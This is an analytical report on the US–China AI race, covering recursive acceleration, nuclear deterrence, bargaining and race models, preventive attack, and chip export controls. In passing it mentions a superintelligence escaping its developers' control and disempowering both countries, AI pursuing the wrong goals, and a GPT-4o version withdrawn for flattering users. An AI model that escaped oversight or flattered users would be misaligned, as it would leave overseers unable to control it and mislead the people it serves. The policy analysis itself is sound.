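A shortage of compute could still limit how much AI speeds up AI research. By one estimate, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so new ideas would have to wait for chips to test them. AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. Code that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its potential can at most double in speed, and progress will slow once AI has used up gains of that kind. A compute shortage would slow everyone's research, but China's more, because China has far fewer chips.

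### Would a small lead grow?

A lead can grow even if the loop never sustains itself. The four-month lag in May 2026 equaled about 8 points on Epoch's index. If both sides progressed twice as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would be about 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relatively small differences in technical skill could become large differences in capability and power.

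But the lag might change. Chinese laboratories keep up partly by learning from American models, and faster progress at the frontier would give them more to learn from. Delaney notes that if China can still steal the parameters of American models well into an acceleration in AI progress, a large lead may never appear. Even with the same models, though, China might be unable to compete because it has less compute to run them on. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe predict that the major powers will reach each AI milestone at nearly the same time. That prediction was reasonable given conditions in 2025, when companies released their best models quickly. A laboratory that kept its strongest systems secret and used them mainly for research would give its rivals much less to copy.

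In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that one state will gain absolute dominance at any single moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and to arrive in some fields long before others. Many benefits will take years to appear, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make the products. He thinks biology and strategic decision-making are too complex and too subject to chance for extra intelligence to bring proportionate gains. He also expects developers to need new methods beyond today's language models, which would make progress even more uneven.

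The economic evidence so far supports him. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years. The model also allows for a *narrow* acceleration, in which AI improves very quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while the rest of the economy hardly changes.

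Gradual progress can still produce a large gap if one side advances much faster than the other. Mazarr himself wants the United States to keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind, which makes sense only if falling decisively behind is possible. Uneven progress could also give one state a dangerous advantage. Software is one of the fields where a narrow acceleration is most likely, and a state that pulled far ahead in software could gain such an advantage in cyber operations even if its factories had not improved.

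### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Even a large lead in AI might not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. The political scientist James Fearon argues this in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, and he means the argument to cover everything from current models to superintelligence. He says that if we assume AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy could protect anyone, and there would be little point in racing because people couldn't trust even their own government with such power. He therefore asks what a superintelligence would struggle to do.

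Nuclear weapons changed war because they allow a state to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side in a war between great powers could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

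To escape this situation, a leading power would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeeded would be only 37 percent. Planners could add backups, but they could never rehearse the strike against the real target, so even a superintelligence would have no sound way to estimate its chances. The defender can make the strike harder by using decoys and choosing its movements at random, since an AI cannot predict a coin toss without the information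 needed to calculate the result. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any possible computer.

Cyberattacks could also disarm a rival, but Fearon expects their effects to be temporary. An attacker that disabled the command system would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. Nuclear forces already rely on *air gaps*, which keep critical computers disconnected from outside networks, and a frightened state could extend them. Some links, such as radio to submarines, have to stay open. Fearon would protect these with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes.

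A perfect defence would be harder still, in his view, because it would have to stop every method of attack. Attackers can use missiles that change course unpredictably and surround them with decoys. If no missile could get through, a state could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia's worries about American missile defences seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances on its own.

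Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches the same conclusion from the general nature of war. Capable enemies learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose some of the time. Germany defeated France in 1940 with a brilliant plan that could have ended with the German army surrounded. An AI might pick the best gamble, but it could still fail, and few governments would risk losing several cities. Delaney thinks even an ingenious attack on a nuclear arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

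This case has two weaknesses. The first is the people who control the weapons. Fearon admits he has no good answer if AI could identify, brainwash or blackmail them. He groups this with mind control, which seems fanciful, but intelligence services already use blackmail, and an air gap does not prevent it. An attacker would still have to corrupt enough people across submarines, missile bases and headquarters without being caught, so the plan would again depend on many uncertain steps.

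The other is time, because Fearon's countermeasures work if the defender can put them in place before the attacker is ready, and building submarines takes years. He accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against forces as they are now arranged. He thinks a deliberate attack would remain unlikely, and worries more about a costly arms race to restore deterrence, or a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. So AI would probably not give a leading power a reliable way to disarm China, but there might be a period in which neither government was sure of that.

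### Power without conquest

The nuclear argument is about whether one state can invade another or overthrow its government by force. A decisive strategic advantage is broader, because its holder gets its way across all levers of power. Delaney would count China as disempowered if the Communist Party lost control or if the country stopped being a great power. North Korea shows the difference, since its nuclear weapons protect the Kim family from invasion but have not made the country a great power. If China could still destroy American cities but had little say in world affairs, Fearon's argument would hold, but China would still have suffered the outcome Beijing fears.

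A lead in AI could most clearly give one state decisive power by leaving its rivals far behind economically. A much richer leader could set the terms of trade, attract other countries' allies and decide who gets the best technology. Fearon argues that even massive growth would not give one nuclear power a meaningful military advantage over another. That seems right about territory, but nuclear threats would do little to counter economic pressure. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war over an invasion, but hardly over a new trade rule or a lost export market, and it might suffer a long series of such losses without any one being worth fighting over. The main reasons to doubt this outcome are therefore economic. The gains from AI have been slow to arrive, and a rival that can copy the technology would share in them.

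Weisiger thinks cyber operations are the area where AI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin, but he doubts they could leave a country defenceless. No cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try. But this record may be a poor guide to attacks by much better AI, and power companies, banks and hospitals cannot disconnect from the outside world as thoroughly as a missile base can. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* uses the 2023 discovery of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years, to show how little a state may know about its own vulnerability to cyberattack.

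Fearon is less certain about cyber operations than about nuclear weapons. If one side could find all its enemy's intrusions while shutting down the enemy's communications and surveillance, its conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least for a while, but he does not know whether this is realistic. The same tools also help defenders find and repair weaknesses, so the danger is greatest while only one side has them. During that time, a leading power might win a limited war, for example over disputed territory, without threatening its rival's survival, which would make its advantage serious but not decisive.

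Political subversion could weaken a country without military force. Weisiger doubts that any message could turn soldiers or citizens against their core interests, and he suggests that people who suspected foreign AI propaganda would become more nationalistic. Fearon also considers mass persuasion fanciful. He expects AI to make people more divided and less trusting, which is already happening without much help from AI. If they are right, a foreign power probably could not take control of public opinion, but a country could still become too divided to act, and Fearon counts subversion among the most worrying effects of AGI. A leading power could not easily monopolize subversion, however. Fearon expects individuals and small groups to use it too, and open societies such as the United States are already suffering from it.

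None of these routes looks as quick or as certain as the comparison with the Conquistadors implies. Economic eclipse is the hardest to deter, but it is slow enough to give a rival years to respond. Cyber superiority could come faster, but it would probably not last. A leading power that combined all these routes might get close to a decisive advantage. The existing replies mostly deal with one threat at a time and barely cover that case.

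### What rivals believe

China's leaders will form their own view before scholars settle the question. Delaney puts the chance at about 70 percent that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He thinks Chinese intelligence will follow American progress closely and that American laboratories are unlikely to keep it out. If AI progress accelerated over months or years, Beijing would have time to notice. China would also have reason to worry that an American superintelligence could escape American control and disempower both countries.

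His main reason on the other side is that nuclear deterrence would probably survive. China might also fail to see a real danger. More of its influential figures doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, and spies who report what a laboratory has built may not know how it will affect the balance of power. The 70 percent figure is one analyst's judgement about beliefs that may not have formed yet. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

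Those views could change faster than the facts. Mueller argues that deterrence depends less on the real pace and effects of AI than on what decision-makers believe about them. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain decisive power has the same motives to race or attack as one that is right. Such a mistake is easier to make because, as Fearon points out, an attack cannot be rehearsed. That should discourage the attacker, but it also means no exercise could prove to Beijing that its missiles would survive an AI it had never seen. The leading state might also overrate its own advantage, as American officials did with the atomic bomb, and take risks as a result.

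Mueller therefore advises a leading power with an anxious rival not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He doubts that the US government could do much to lower expectations, because the companies and individuals who promote AGI have a louder voice and want to attract investment.

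## When would rivals race harder or strike first?

A state that expects its rival to gain decisive power can speed up its own AI programme, attack the rival's, or accept the result. Bargaining models explain why a state might attack now if it expects to be weaker later. Race games explain why two states might hurry to build something they both consider dangerous.

### Why peaceful bargains fail

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that agree on who would probably win should prefer to divide the prize accordingly without fighting. James Fearon made this argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and gave reasons why states fight anyway. One is that states bluff about their strength, so they may disagree about who would win. Another is the commitment problem, which is that a rising state cannot bind itself to stay generous once it is strong. Robert Powell showed in *War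 as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large and rapid shift in power can cause war in this way even if neither side is mistaken about anything.

A simplified version of Powell's model shows how large the shift has to be. In every period, two states divide a prize worth 1, such as influence over a region. Either can start a war, which causes each side a one-time loss of c and gives the winner the whole prize permanently. Both states value a gain in the next period at d times the same gain today, where d is less than 1. Owning the whole prize forever is therefore worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1−d). One state is in decline, and its chance of winning a war falls from p1 today to p2 in the next period and stays there.

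If the declining state attacks today, it can expect p1/(1−d) − c. If it waits, the most its rival can give it today is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period, the rival could expect (1−p2)/(1−d) − c from a war, so it will not settle for less than that. This leaves at most p2/(1−d) + c for the declining state. It attacks if war is better than even this best possible deal:

p1/(1−d) − c > 1 + d[p2/(1−d) + c]

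If d is 0.9, owning the prize forever is worth 10, and the model gives these results:

| Chance of winning now (p1) | Chance later (p2) | Cost of war (c) | Value of attacking | Best value of waiting | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 4.0 | 2.8 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.7 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.6 | No |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | Yes, narrowly |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 8.0 | 9.1 | No |

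Whether a state attacks depends more on the size of the shift it expects and the cost of war than on its present strength. In the last two rows, a weak state that expects to lose everything attacks, while a strong state that expects a small decline does not. In this model, a state whose chance of winning stays the same never attacks, whatever its strength.

A declining state has less reason to attack if its decline is gradual, because the rising state has time to compensate it along the way. Suppose the fall from 0.5 to 0.1 took four periods, with a drop of 0.1 in each. At a cost of 1, waiting would then be worth up to about 4.8, compared with 4 for attacking, so the declining state would keep the peace. Patience makes war more likely, because a government that cares little about the future has little reason to fight over it. If d were 0.5 instead of 0.9, no state in the table would attack.

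In the model, both states know all the numbers, but real governments would have to guess how much AI will change the balance of power. The decline is also inevitable in the model, whereas a real leading power could slow its AI development to avoid a war. And the model allows only a war that settles everything, although an attack on an AI programme might aim just to destroy some data centres and gain a year or two.

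That last omission matters for nuclear-armed states. In the model, a state with even odds and a d of 0.9 would never attack if its losses from war exceeded about 2.1, or a fifth of the prize's full value. Losses from a nuclear war would surely be greater than that, so the danger comes from attacks that seem easy to contain and likely to bring only small losses. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, suggest that a state losing the race to superintelligence might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories because such attacks seem less likely to provoke nuclear retaliation. Data centres have already been attacked in war, as when Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

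### Who would attack first?

The main study of preventive war over AI, Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), concludes that the probability of such a war is low in absolute terms. Burdette and Demelash asked how the approach of AGI would affect relations between states, without trying to settle whether AGI is technically possible. They identified the variables that push states towards preventive war and applied them to three scenarios. They found that a state was more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting a monopoly. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

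Under the bargaining model, a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more dangerous than one about to lose the race. It would know what it stood to lose, whereas the losing state has to decide on war before anyone knows what AGI can do. Its AI might also reduce its losses in an attack and make the attack more likely to succeed. Such a state may still hold back, as the United States did when it had an atomic monopoly. But if Burdette and Demelash are right, a leading power that wants to prevent war has to worry about its own temptation to attack as well as its rival's.

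Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, concluded from the study that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Advisers who tell government leaders that AI could transform the balance of power might therefore give them a reason to attack, but keeping quiet would leave leaders unprepared if the balance did change.

Even a Chinese government that believed in AGI might prefer not to attack. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that Beijing might be content to let the United States develop AGI first, then copy the technology and use it better. It might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. An attack would be hard to carry out as well. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that AI progress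 has no obvious threshold at which to strike.

The copying strategy works only if secrets leak. Katzke and Futerman point out that if China can steal American research, it can keep up and the United States gains little by racing, but if American security is good enough to stop the theft, China loses its peaceful way of keeping up and may turn to force. They also cite a war game about the race to build radically transformative AI, in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. War games show what players can imagine doing, so they are weak evidence of how often governments would do it.

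### Why states race towards something dangerous

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the decision to race as a game between two identical countries. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by spending less on reducing risks. Exactly one country will build AGI and get A, and the other will get a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, below one half. If either country accelerates, both bear a loss, called r here, for the added risk of disaster.

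Accelerating while the other country is cautious improves a country's prospects by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds r, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If r is larger, this becomes a *coordination game*. Each country wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, so mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable.

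Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner and 2 to the loser, and a cautious country has a one in four chance of beating one that accelerates. Suppose also that acceleration by either country adds a risk that leaves each worse off by r on average. If both are cautious, each can expect 6. A country that accelerates alone can expect 8 minus r, so it is tempted if r is 1 but not if r is 3. If its rival is accelerating, a country should accelerate too, whatever the value of r, because it bears the added risk either way.

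This last result depends on the assumption that two racing countries create no more risk than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that relaxing it would change the game. If a second racer added enough danger, a country might sensibly stay cautious even while its rival raced. The model also assumes that both countries have the same information and gain equally from winning. It leaves out the possibility that a follower does better than the leader by benefiting from the leader's work.

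In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and they earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. The chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round is p. If each country has to stick to one pace, mutual caution is stable when

(1−p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − r] < C − F

Here C is a country's payoff per round when both countries are cautious, and F is its payoff when it accelerates alone. In the example with r equal to 1, the expression in square brackets also equals 1. C must then exceed F by about 0.11 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, and by 1 if the chance is 50 percent. Mutual caution is therefore much harder to sustain when AGI seems close.

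Countries that can react to each other may do better. Each could stay cautious until the other accelerates, then accelerate permanently. This threat can keep both cautious if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and mutual caution leaves both better off than mutual racing. It works only if each can tell when the other has accelerated. A government that cares about the future has more reason to cooperate in this game but more reason to attack in the bargaining model, because the declining state in that model cannot count on having a good future to protect.

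Repeated play does not always help. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a series of games. In the first, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes competition worse. Cooperation to prevent the spread of AGI becomes possible only when the model includes risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals. In both studies, cooperation therefore depends largely on whether governments believe they share a serious danger.

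### Is the race a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman think that anyone who accepts the usual argument for racing to superintelligence should also accept that a race would endanger all the rivals. The argument assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. If so, a race could provoke a war. An AI powerful enough to defeat any army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own country's democracy. On these assumptions, a government would prefer mutual restraint to winning a race.

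Katzke and Futerman call this situation a *trust dilemma*, another name for the coordination game. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they believe imperfect verification could be enough.

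This result depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, a country would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would also show restraint. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis would hold even if governments only mildly preferred restraint, and the structure of the game would be the same. But a mild preference would require much more trust, which the United States and China do not have.

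In another of their examples, a government that wants to survive could still choose to race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and considers that just as bad as losing control. The United States will go ahead, despite the danger to everyone. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent.

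The mathematics allows for both outcomes, so the two models differ on how governments judge the stakes. If leaders think that winning is worth the added risk, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and will race even if they trust each other. If they think the risk outweighs the gain from winning, they are in a trust dilemma, and trust can stop them from racing. Washington and Beijing may judge the risk differently, and a government that sees a trust dilemma cannot be sure that its rival does too.

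An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, allows for more than two racers. The teams differ in skill and can give up safety to go faster. The first to finish wins, but if it has neglected safety, its AI may cause a disaster that harms everyone. The researchers found that adding teams, or making them more hostile to each other, can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. This gives some support to having a dominant developer, because a team with a large lead in skill can be careful and still win.

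They also found, to their surprise, that information could make the race more dangerous, because teams may take greater risks when they know more about one another's capabilities and their own. A team that knows its rival is close has a clear reason to cut corners. Abraham and colleagues object that this model does not explain why anyone invests in the race at all, but the finding is still relevant to proposals to calm the competition through openness.

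### Would faster progress be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a fast, open race could be safer than a slow one. In her chapter of a work written with colleagues, she argues that the greatest danger is the period before AGI arrives, when states have to guess what their rivals can do and how they will react. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She reasons that a shorter period would leave fewer chances for a disastrous mistake. Once AGI arrives, it could help governments simulate crises, and shared simulations might show both sides where a blockade or sanctions would lead.

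Miles Brundage, in another chapter, thinks the speed of the race is itself the danger, because companies in a hurry cut corners. In 2025, outside experts usually had days or weeks to test a frontier model before its release, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures partly explain this change, but he notes that companies kept releasing models with problems they could have found beforehand, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw because it flattered users too much. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said that each might relax its safeguards if competitors did.

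He expects governments to give in to the same pressure as they adopt AI for national security. One result could be a *flash war*, in which automated systems react to each other and cause serious damage before people can intervene. Another could be that a state strikes first because it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Governments had years during the Cold War to develop deterrence and set up hotlines, but with AI they might have only weeks before it seemed too late to act.

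Brundage has better evidence for his main claim, although most of it concerns companies, and states may behave differently. Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to follow each other's progress through published tests, computing power and similar signs. She admits that a country that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own could fall behind. A race makes that fear worse, so her combination of speed and openness may be hard to achieve. She also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so the uncertain period she wants to shorten would be very long. Brundage expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, which would leave little of that period.

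The bargaining model also weakens Kreps's argument, because a sudden shift in power is harder to compensate for than a gradual one. Kreps is right that misjudgement can lead governments into war, but accurate news of a rival's progress could also provoke an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe think it might have done so in the 1940s.

### How to avert an attack

Mueller points out that a motive for war is not enough to cause one, because leaders must also decide that attacking is a good idea. His chapter for Kreps and colleagues describes three strategies for dissuading them: protection, threats of retaliation and reassurance. In the bargaining model, protection makes an attack less likely to succeed, threats of retaliation increase the harm an attacker expects to suffer, and reassurance makes waiting more attractive.

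*Protection* includes air defences, concealment, stronger buildings, cybersecurity and spare capacity in other places. The United States has an advantage because its AI industry is large and spread out. But most of the costs come at the start, and an attacker can look for whatever the defender has left exposed. Private companies may also resist security measures that slow them down. Mueller also counts striking the enemy's weapons first as protection, though he warns that this could start the war it was meant to prevent.

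He has since developed the defensive part of this idea. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare for adversaries with AI-enabled forces. They intend the strategy to avoid disaster however fast AI develops and to leave leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

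*Threats of retaliation* may cost less, since both the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. They work best against large attacks. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, and crippling the whole industry would take enough force to risk a major war. Cyberattacks, arson and the bribing of engineers are much harder to deter, because the victim may not know who was responsible and would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over them. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI industry in return might not deter them either, because a state that is losing the race could gain from an exchange that set both sides back.

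A government can make its threats clearer by announcing exactly what would trigger a response. But Mueller notes that a rival can then do anything short of the trigger without fear, and that leaders dislike giving up their freedom to decide. In the past decade, presidents of both the United States and Russia have often failed to carry out such threats.

*Reassurance* means convincing a rival that it will be safe if it does not attack. Joint research, exchanges of technology and openness about AI projects could help. A leading power could even leave its data centres exposed to attack, so that its rival could still punish it for breaking a promise. Mueller expects reassurance between Washington and Beijing to be difficult, at least for now, because reputations change slowly and a suspicious government can always find something that confirms its fears. Rewards also need to be believable, so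 they work best when they last only as long as both sides behave well.

These strategies can undermine each other. A state cannot fully protect its data centres while leaving them vulnerable to reassure its rival, and sharing technology may help the rival attack. The forces that make retaliation credible can look like preparations for a first strike. Mueller therefore favours measures that serve one purpose without harming the others. Spare computing capacity makes an attack less useful but threatens nobody. Better ways to trace cyberattacks make retaliation more credible without endangering a rival that leaves American AI alone.

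## Can the leading power keep rivals behind by controlling chips?

Chip controls limit a rival's capabilities directly, unlike protection, retaliation and reassurance, which work by influencing its decisions. A country without enough compute cannot train the most powerful models, even if its government wants to. The United States has used chip controls against China since 2022.

### Why governments can control compute

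Advanced AI chips depend on very few companies, chiefly Nvidia as designer, TSMC as manufacturer and ASML as supplier of the machines that print the circuits. A government with influence over these three firms can largely decide who gets the chips.

The US government has such influence partly because of *foreign direct product rules*, which require a US licence for certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment, even if the goods never enter the United States. Washington also needs cooperative allies. The Biden administration coordinated its controls of October 2022 with the Netherlands and Japan, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). Cooperation costs these allies money. The Dutch company ASML still expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, Eastland reports in *US Congress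 moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

### From a licence rule to a smaller training run

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, sets a performance limit for chips. Sellers need a licence to export faster chips to China, and BIS can refuse it. This leaves Chinese laboratories with fewer and slower chips. The computation in a training run equals the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time, so a laboratory with a quarter of the chips must train for four times as long or settle for a quarter of the computation. It also can't run as many experiments, which slows its search for better methods.

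Chips get past the controls at every step. Smugglers evade the licensing rules, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating over Nvidia chips that may have gone to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of its chips had reached China. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them, as The Business Times reports in *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

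Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia, and use them from China over the internet. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that such remote access supplied 24 percent of China's AI compute, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

Export controls cannot take away the chips that Chinese companies already own, but a stockpile quickly becomes less useful for training leading models. The compute used to train these models has grown about fourfold a year. If that continues, a stockpile just large enough to train a leading model today will provide only a quarter of the necessary compute next year and a sixteenth the year after.

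China can also make its own chips, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2026 to be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured by performance. Controls on chip-making machines and *high-bandwidth memory*, which supplies data to a chip fast enough to keep it working, help keep that output low. Chinese companies can get around the shortage of factories at home by designing chips and paying foreign factories to make them.

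The last leak, copying from American models and methods, bypasses hardware altogether, and chip controls do nothing to prevent it.

### How US policy has changed

US controls and Chinese countermeasures have developed together since late 2024. The table draws mainly on Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) for the US measures and on Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) for the Chinese ones.

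| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment | – |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to chips sent to other countries for Chinese companies | – |
| December 2024 | New controls on equipment and high-bandwidth memory | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| April 2025 | Tariffs on most trading partners | Controls on seven rare earths |
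| October–November 2025 | Trade truce with China | Wider rare-earth controls, then a one-year suspension |
| Around the end of 2025 | Approval of H200 sales to China | – |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access to chips | Threat of countermeasures; suspensions extended to January 2027 |

The aims of the controls have widened. BIS said its October 2023 rules reinforced earlier limits on China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described the December 2024 rules as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry.

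In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. Countries in the second tier, such as India and the United Arab Emirates, objected to being kept at least a generation behind. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It later allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, an older chip, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. China then restricted imports, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s there, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026).

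On 16 November 2026 the administration announced a rule limiting the rental of advanced chips in data centres abroad. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The rule took effect three days later. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the seller must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

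The limit is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed it. That is less than 1 percent of the capacity Epoch AI attributes to one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts at many separate data centres. These might be enough to serve customers, but a large training run needs closely connected chips, and the rule counts linked data centres as one.

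Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to keep serving their Chinese customers. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories.

Several gaps remain. The National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover chips inside the United States, so a Chinese company could in principle rent them there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an exemption for chips used only to recommend products or content, and notes that the government formally removed an unenforced control on exports of *model weights*, a trained model's parameters.

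The rule may also be open to legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it supported a bill to extend its powers. It now claims that the 2023 rules already covered data centres where Chinese companies used more than half the compute.

During a visit to Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its current Blackwell chips to China in "two years or three years", once it had something newer, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. Congress may take the decision away from him. In early December congressional leaders agreed to add three bills to the annual defence package, which had yet to pass. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip sales to China,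 the Match Act would press allies to adopt US restrictions on chip-making equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to report their location.

### How far the controls have held China back

Nobody can observe how much compute China would have without the chip controls. China's small share of the world's compute is consistent with the controls having worked, but it may also reflect American companies' much higher spending on data centres and China's own restrictions on some imports.

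The rule on remote access is easier to assess because there is an estimate of the share of China's compute it targets. If that estimate of 24 percent is right and the United States enforces the rule fully, Chinese developers would lose about a quarter of their compute. With compute growing fourfold a year, they would need about two and a half months to replace it. The real loss would probably be smaller, since some customers would qualify for the exemption or stay below the limit. Owners of chips in Malaysia might also smuggle them into China, according to Mint. American companies, though, could rent the capacity that Chinese customers gave up. The historian Chris Miller told Mint that the rule was "a pretty big shift" as long as there was "at least half-hearted enforcement".

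Chip controls appear to have held back China's models much less than its hardware. The United States has between 5 and 14 times as much AI compute as China, depending on the measure. If capability depended only on compute, and compute grew fourfold a year, China would be 14 to 23 months behind. Its actual lag is about half a year. This comparison is crude, because national totals include chips that serve customers, and the American total is divided among several large companies. But ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind without American chips, methods and model outputs, which is close to the bottom of that range. So copying may have cancelled more than half of the lead that hardware would otherwise give.

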